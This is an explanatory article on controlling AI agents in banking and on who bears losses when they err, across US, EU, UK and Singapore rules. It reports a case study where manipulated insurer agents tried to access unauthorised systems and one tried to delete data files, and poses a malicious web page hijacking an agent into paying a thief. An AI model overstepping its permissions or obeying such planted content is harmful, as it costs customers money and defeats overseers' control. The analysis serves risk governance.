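An approval trigger can depend on more than the size of a transaction. A £10,000 threshold would have sent the £18,400 invoice to a clerk, but not the same fraud at £9,000. The bank could also require approval for any payment to a new supplier or, as in the rule described earlier, to an account that has changed. If the three triggers cover 80, 50 and 30 of its 2,000 monthly payments, without overlap, a clerk has 160 payments to review each month, which takes 16 hours at six minutes each.

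The final version also introduces "least agency", which means giving an agent only the permissions and access it needs for its task, according to 葉. For the invoice agent, this could mean permission to read invoices and propose payments but not to edit supplier records. The agent then needs less oversight, because it can no longer take some of the most dangerous actions. In one of the guidance's case studies, a large life insurer tested its agents and found that people could manipulate them into trying to enter systems they had no permission to use, and one agent tried to delete data files, DIGIT reports.

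Some personnel practices still apply to agents, although the final guidance dropped the draft's suggestion of adapting human resources controls to treat them as "synthetic employees". It recommends a unique identifier for every agent, so that the firm's systems can distinguish its actions from those of staff. If the invoice agent had used a clerk's login, an investigator would have struggled to tell which of them changed the account number.

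Triggers do not help if nobody can stop the agent afterwards. Stephen T, an individual who responded to the consultation, pointed to the draft's statement that overriding an agent's actions "can be difficult or impossible" and asked for firms to test that they can deactivate important or high-risk agents. In such a test, a bank should count the payments that still go out after someone deactivates the agent, including any the agent has already scheduled or passed to another agent.

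## Who must provide the controls and who pays when they fail

Different rules govern a bank's controls and its duty to refund customers, so a bank can break the law by running weak controls before any payment goes wrong, and can owe a refund even if its controls are good. Lawmakers wrote most of these rules before AI agents existed.

### United States: guidance that leaves agents out

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, covers how banks should test and oversee their models. On 17 April it replaced SR 11-7, a supervisory letter that had been the main US text on the subject since 2011. Two other federal regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, issued the same guidance. Under it, a bank should normally validate a model before first use, compare its results with actual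 outcomes, and have independent experts with enough standing to force changes. The regulators expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with over $30 billion in assets.

A footnote in SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance's definition of a model also excludes software that applies fixed rules not based on statistical or economic theory. For the bank with the invoice agent, SR 26-2 therefore covers a statistical fraud score on each payment, but not the agent that proposes the payment or the policy engine that checks it.

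The guidance is not enforceable even for the models it covers, and regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. The bank must still decide for itself which controls the excluded tools need, and regulators can still act against violations of law and "unsafe or unsound practices". If a bank let an agent send unlimited wire transfers and kept no log, an examiner could call that unsafe, but would have to argue from general principles. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants regulators to scrap recent policies that make such criticism harder.

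In April, the OCC promised to issue a formal request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents, "in the near future" (*Model Risk Management*, 2026). In June, the OCC still described the request as planned, according to Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks*. In late September, the federal guidance still did not cover agents, according to Pape's *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (2026).

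Regulators have been questioning banks directly about their use of AI. In June they were not yet telling banks what to do, according to *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (The Financial Express). By October, they were also asking whether banks could control increasingly autonomous systems, according to sources cited in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026). State agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, have gone further, at least in writing. Their umbrella group published questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners may use for AI, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026).

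### European Union: two binding laws

The EU's AI Act binds firms, but its duties for credit scoring do not apply until December 2027. They are split between the company that develops the system and the lender that uses it. The developer must build the system to log events automatically and to let a person understand its limits, override its output and stop it. The developer must also keep monitoring the system after selling it. The lender must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, monitor the system in use and report serious incidents. It must keep the logs for at least six months, or as part of the records that financial law already requires. A lender that builds its own scoring model has both sets of duties. Authorities can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

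These duties generally don't apply to an agent that pays invoices or trades shares, because the Act does not class those uses as high-risk. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, does cover such agents, because it applies to almost all of a financial firm's technology. It makes the board ultimately responsible for technology risk and requires the firm to detect anomalies, test its systems and be able to recover from a failure. If a bank notices at 11:00 that an agent is duplicating payments and classifies the incident as major at 14:00, it must notify its supervisor by 18:00. Even if it delayed the classification, it would have to report the incident within 24 hours of noticing it.

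Under DORA, a bank remains fully responsible when a supplier runs the technology. For important functions, the contract must let the bank inspect the supplier, and the bank must have a plan for ending the arrangement. A small bank may struggle to get such terms from a large AI company. EU supervisors can also oversee the most critical suppliers directly. In November 2025 they designated the first 19, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. DORA doesn't give customers a right to refunds, because it deals with the firm's duties to its supervisor.

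### United Kingdom and Singapore

The FCA applies its existing rules to AI and has not written separate ones. Those rules include the Consumer Duty and the senior managers regime, under which a named executive can face sanctions for not taking reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area. In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised this approach as "wait and see" and asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of the year.

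The Prudential Regulation Authority's (PRA) statement on model risk, SS1/23, has applied since May 2024 to banks that use internal models to calculate their capital. Its definition of a model includes qualitative outputs, so a credit assessment that a language model writes can fall within it, whereas SR 26-2 covers only quantitative estimates. Anand and colleagues report that the Bank of England and the European Central Bank are pressing banks to improve their plans for recovering from AI-related disruption.

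The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) published draft guidelines on AI risk for consultation in November 2025. Unlike SR 26-2, the draft explicitly covers AI agents, and it applies to all financial institutions. Under the draft, firms should have board oversight, an inventory of AI uses, and controls that match each use's impact, its complexity and how heavily the firm relies on it. MAS guidelines do not have the force of law, but an institution that ignores them can expect a worse risk assessment from MAS.

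The Financial Stability Board's October guidance has the least legal force because the board cannot bind firms. Its 12 practices matter only where national authorities adopt them or supervisors start asking firms about them.

| Text | Does it bind? | Does it cover AI agents? |
|---|---|---|
| SR 26-2 (US) | No | No |
| US duty to run a bank safely | Yes | Yes, in general terms |
| AI Act (EU) | Yes, for credit scoring from December 2027 | Only in high-risk uses, such as scoring people for credit |
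| DORA (EU) | Yes | Yes, as part of the firm's technology |
| Consumer Duty and senior managers regime (UK) | Yes | Yes, in general terms |
| SS1/23 (UK) | Sets the PRA's expectations | Where the agent's model meets its definition |
| MAS draft guidelines (Singapore) | No, but they would affect MAS's assessment | Yes, expressly |
| Financial Stability Board guidance | No | Yes, expressly |

### How responsibility divides

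Supervisors hold the bank responsible for its controls, whoever supplies them. But when a customer's agent makes a purchase, at least four other parties can affect the result.

| Party | What it controls | When it usually bears a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | Logins, limits, holds | The customer did not authorise the payment |
| Supplier of the agent or its model | How the agent interprets instructions | Its contract or consumer law makes it pay, often up to a cap |
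| Payment network | Rules for disputes | Rarely, as it mostly moves losses between the customer's bank and the merchant |
| Merchant | Description, price, delivery | The goods do not arrive or differ from the description |
| Customer | Instructions, choice of agent | She authorised the payment and the merchant delivered |

The supplier may be two companies, because many agents run on a model that another company built. The customer normally has a contract only with the company whose agent she uses.

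### A ticket to the wrong Portland

Suppose a customer in Chicago tells her agent to book a flight to Portland for a wedding, for no more than $700. The wedding is in Portland, Maine. The agent logs in to her bank account and pays $640 for a non-refundable ticket to Portland, Oregon. US airlines generally let customers cancel for free within 24 hours of booking if the flight is at least a week away, but she doesn't notice the mistake for three days.

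She asks her bank first. Regulation E limits a US consumer's liability for unauthorised electronic transfers. Under the definition in Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement*, a transfer is unauthorised if someone else initiated it "without actual authority" and the customer received no benefit. She gave the agent her login and the task, so the bank will probably owe her nothing.

The legal reason the customer bears the $640 is less certain. Regulation E treats a transfer as authorised if the customer gave access to the person who made it, until she tells the bank that the person is no longer allowed to make transfers. But the regulation defines a person as a human being or an organisation, which excludes software. A court could decide that the customer made the payment herself, using the agent as a tool, or that the company running the agent is the person she gave access to. She bears the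 $640 under either reading. No regulator or court has decided the point, according to Colliander (2026), in *Bankerna*.

The airline sold a valid ticket to the city the agent chose. In nearly every US state, software can form a binding contract even if no person reviewed the contract. Paying by credit card would not have helped much, because the right to dispute a charge covers goods that never arrive or differ from what the seller agreed to supply, not a buyer's mistake. The airline would be in a weaker position if its own chatbot had given the agent the wrong destination. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's wrong answer about bereavement fares.

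That leaves the agent's supplier, whose terms may cap or exclude such claims. She would have to show that the agent misread her instruction, which did not say which Portland she meant. Her case would be stronger if the agent could see the wedding's address in her calendar, but the supplier probably holds the record of what the agent read. European law might not help her either. A new EU product liability law, which applies from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, but it covers injury, damaged property and lost data, not purely financial losses. An EU customer whose agent bought the wrong shoes online could usually return them within 14 days, but that right does not cover airline tickets.

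Small changes to the facts can move the loss:

| What happened | Who probably bears the loss in the US |
|---|---|
| The agent chose the wrong Portland | Customer |
| The agent ignored the $700 limit and paid $1,400 | Customer, if the rule on people given access applies to agents |
| The agent bought another ticket after she told the bank to cut it off | Bank |
| A thief stole her login from the supplier and took $3,000 | Bank, except for $50 if she reports it within two business days of learning of the theft |
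| The airline issued a ticket for a different flight from the one it confirmed | Airline |

If she reports the theft later, she can owe up to $500, and there is no limit on what she can owe for unauthorized transfers made more than 60 days after the bank sent the statement showing the first one. According to Wells Fargo's agreement, these protections do not apply to business accounts or wire transfers. A company whose invoice agent pays a thief therefore depends much more on its contracts.

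The hardest case is when a malicious web page takes over an agent and makes it send, say, $900 to a thief. If the law treats the agent like a relative the thief fooled, the payment is authorised and the customer loses the $900. If the law treats it as a tool the thief used without permission, the bank must refund all or nearly all of the money. The bank may see the same login and the same kind of transfer in a hijacking as in an honest mistake. To tell them apart, it needs to know what the agent read before it paid.

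The bank normally has ten business days to investigate, or up to 45 days if it provisionally credits the account. Regulation E does not let the bank force the agent's supplier to hand over its logs within that time. The statute behind Regulation E requires the bank to prove that the payment was authorised, so missing logs could hurt the bank as well as the customer. Similarly, under EU law, a record showing that someone used the customer's credentials does not by itself prove that she authorised the payment.

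### Banks' new terms for AI agents

By October, banks had detected AI agents operating inside customers' accounts, according to CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*. Several have since changed their terms to make customers bear the resulting losses. From 24 November, requests from an outside agent to Wells Fargo "may be treated as if they came directly from you", according to the bank's summary, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement*. Faisal (2026), in *Wells Fargo's New Rule*, quotes firmer wording from the agreement itself, under which such transactions "are deemed to have been initiated and authorized directly by you".

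Colliander reports that Wells Fargo does not promise to check an agent's permissions or review its transactions, and that the customer is responsible even if the agent exceeds its mandate. JPMorgan Chase changed its terms in October to similar effect. Citi's terms make customers bear the loss even if the AI tool leaks their login or is hacked, but these terms do not apply to Citi's own agents.

The banks may not be able to enforce these clauses in full. The terms at Wells Fargo and JPMorgan apply only as far as the law allows, and US law forbids contracts that waive a consumer's rights under Regulation E. If a thief steals a login from an AI supplier and uses it to move money, the payment is probably an unauthorised transfer regardless of Citi's terms.

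The most disputed clause requires Wells Fargo's customers to withdraw an agent's access in time, keep proof that they did so and show it to the bank on request. Suppose a customer cancels her agent on Monday through the supplier's app, and on Wednesday it sends $2,000. If she has not told the bank, Regulation E's rule on people to whom a customer has given access would leave her with the loss. Wells Fargo's spokesperson pointed out that customers can cancel an agent outside the bank's systems, where the bank cannot always see it. The bank could solve much of this problem by giving each agent its own credentials, which the customer can cancel at the bank. Cancelling them would notify the bank and stop the payment in one step, and the bank's log would be proof of when it happened.

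Banks also have a commercial reason to keep AI agents out of customer accounts, because an agent could move idle cash to accounts that pay more interest. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) cites an estimate that paying 3% on the non-interest-bearing deposits of JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo would cost them $47 billion a year, close to half of their combined earnings. The safety concerns may still be valid. Albu reports that regulators privately welcomed the restrictions and that officials think the law on authorisation and liability may need clarifying.

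By December, regulators were examining whether banks were unfairly trying to use their terms to hold customers liable for AI agent losses, according to PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026). California is among them, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026). Lawyers quoted in Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* expect the use of agents to test consumer protection law and lead to litigation.

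### Guidance, binding duties or liability

Industry bodies generally want flexible guidance that applies to all technologies. A detailed rule about agents could be out of date within a year, and a tool that summarises documents does not need the same controls as one that sends money. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's top bank supervisor, similarly favours lighter oversight of low-risk AI (Campbell, 2026, *Bowman*) and thinks banks should decide their own best uses of new technology (Campbell, 2026, *Fed's Bowman*). Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have tools to check that these systems operate safely.

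Flexible guidance does little to help a customer who has to prove what her agent did. In the hijacking case, the evidence exists only if the supplier chose to keep records, and guidance for banks does not bind the supplier. A supplier that expects claims may prefer not to keep those records.

Consumer and reform groups want binding duties, and state attorneys general have asked Congress to move towards them, as Pape reports. A duty to keep records works better here because it applies before anyone knows there will be a dispute. Records show what an agent did more reliably than why it did it, so the duty should cover what the agent read, which tools it used and what limits the customer set, rather than rely on the agent's own explanation. Binding rules have also had mixed results, as Knight Capital's favourable review of its own controls showed.

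Others argue that liability alone would produce the right controls. If suppliers have to pay for all wrong purchases, they will look for the cheapest way to prevent them, and no regulator has to understand the technology. The UK's refund rule for fraud offers some support, since at least one firm tightened its controls because it might have to pay.

The argument depends on victims being able to prove their claims. Suppose a supplier's agents make 10,000 wrong purchases a year, each costing a customer $500, for a total of $5 million. A $2 million control would prevent 80% of them and save customers $4 million. If the supplier paid for every loss, it would buy the control. If only one customer in ten claims and proves the loss, the control saves the supplier $400,000, so letting the errors continue is cheaper. A court could restore the incentive by awarding ten times the loss, but the supplier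 would then pay $5,000 for a $500 mistake, even where the evidence was thin.

The economist Steven Shavell argued in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) that liability works poorly when the party at fault may escape a lawsuit or cannot pay for all the harm it causes. Both conditions are plausible here. An applicant whom a lender wrongly refuses may never find out about the error, and a start-up with $5 million in assets has little more to lose from a $50 million fault than from a $5 million one. Insurance could cover some of the harm, but standard policies have significant gaps in their cover for AI. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* cites a finding that US lawsuits over generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025.

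Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, in effect since December 2024, ties liability for phishing losses to specific duties. Banks must have certain controls, including real-time alerts and a way for customers to block their own accounts. A bank that fails in any of these duties bears the customer's loss. If the bank met its duties but the telecoms company failed to filter scam texts, the telecoms company pays. If both met their duties, the customer bears the loss. A claim depends on whether the companies met their duties, such as sending an alert, so nobody has to prove what the customer was thinking.

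A similar scheme for agents could require separate credentials for each agent, a spending limit, a way to cancel access at the bank and a record of tool calls. It would have to bind the agent's supplier as well as the bank, because the supplier holds much of the evidence. Even if everyone had complied, the customer would still be left with a $640 ticket to Oregon. That may be reasonable, since she could have prevented the mistake by naming the state, but it is harder to defend if the agent ignored an address in her calendar.
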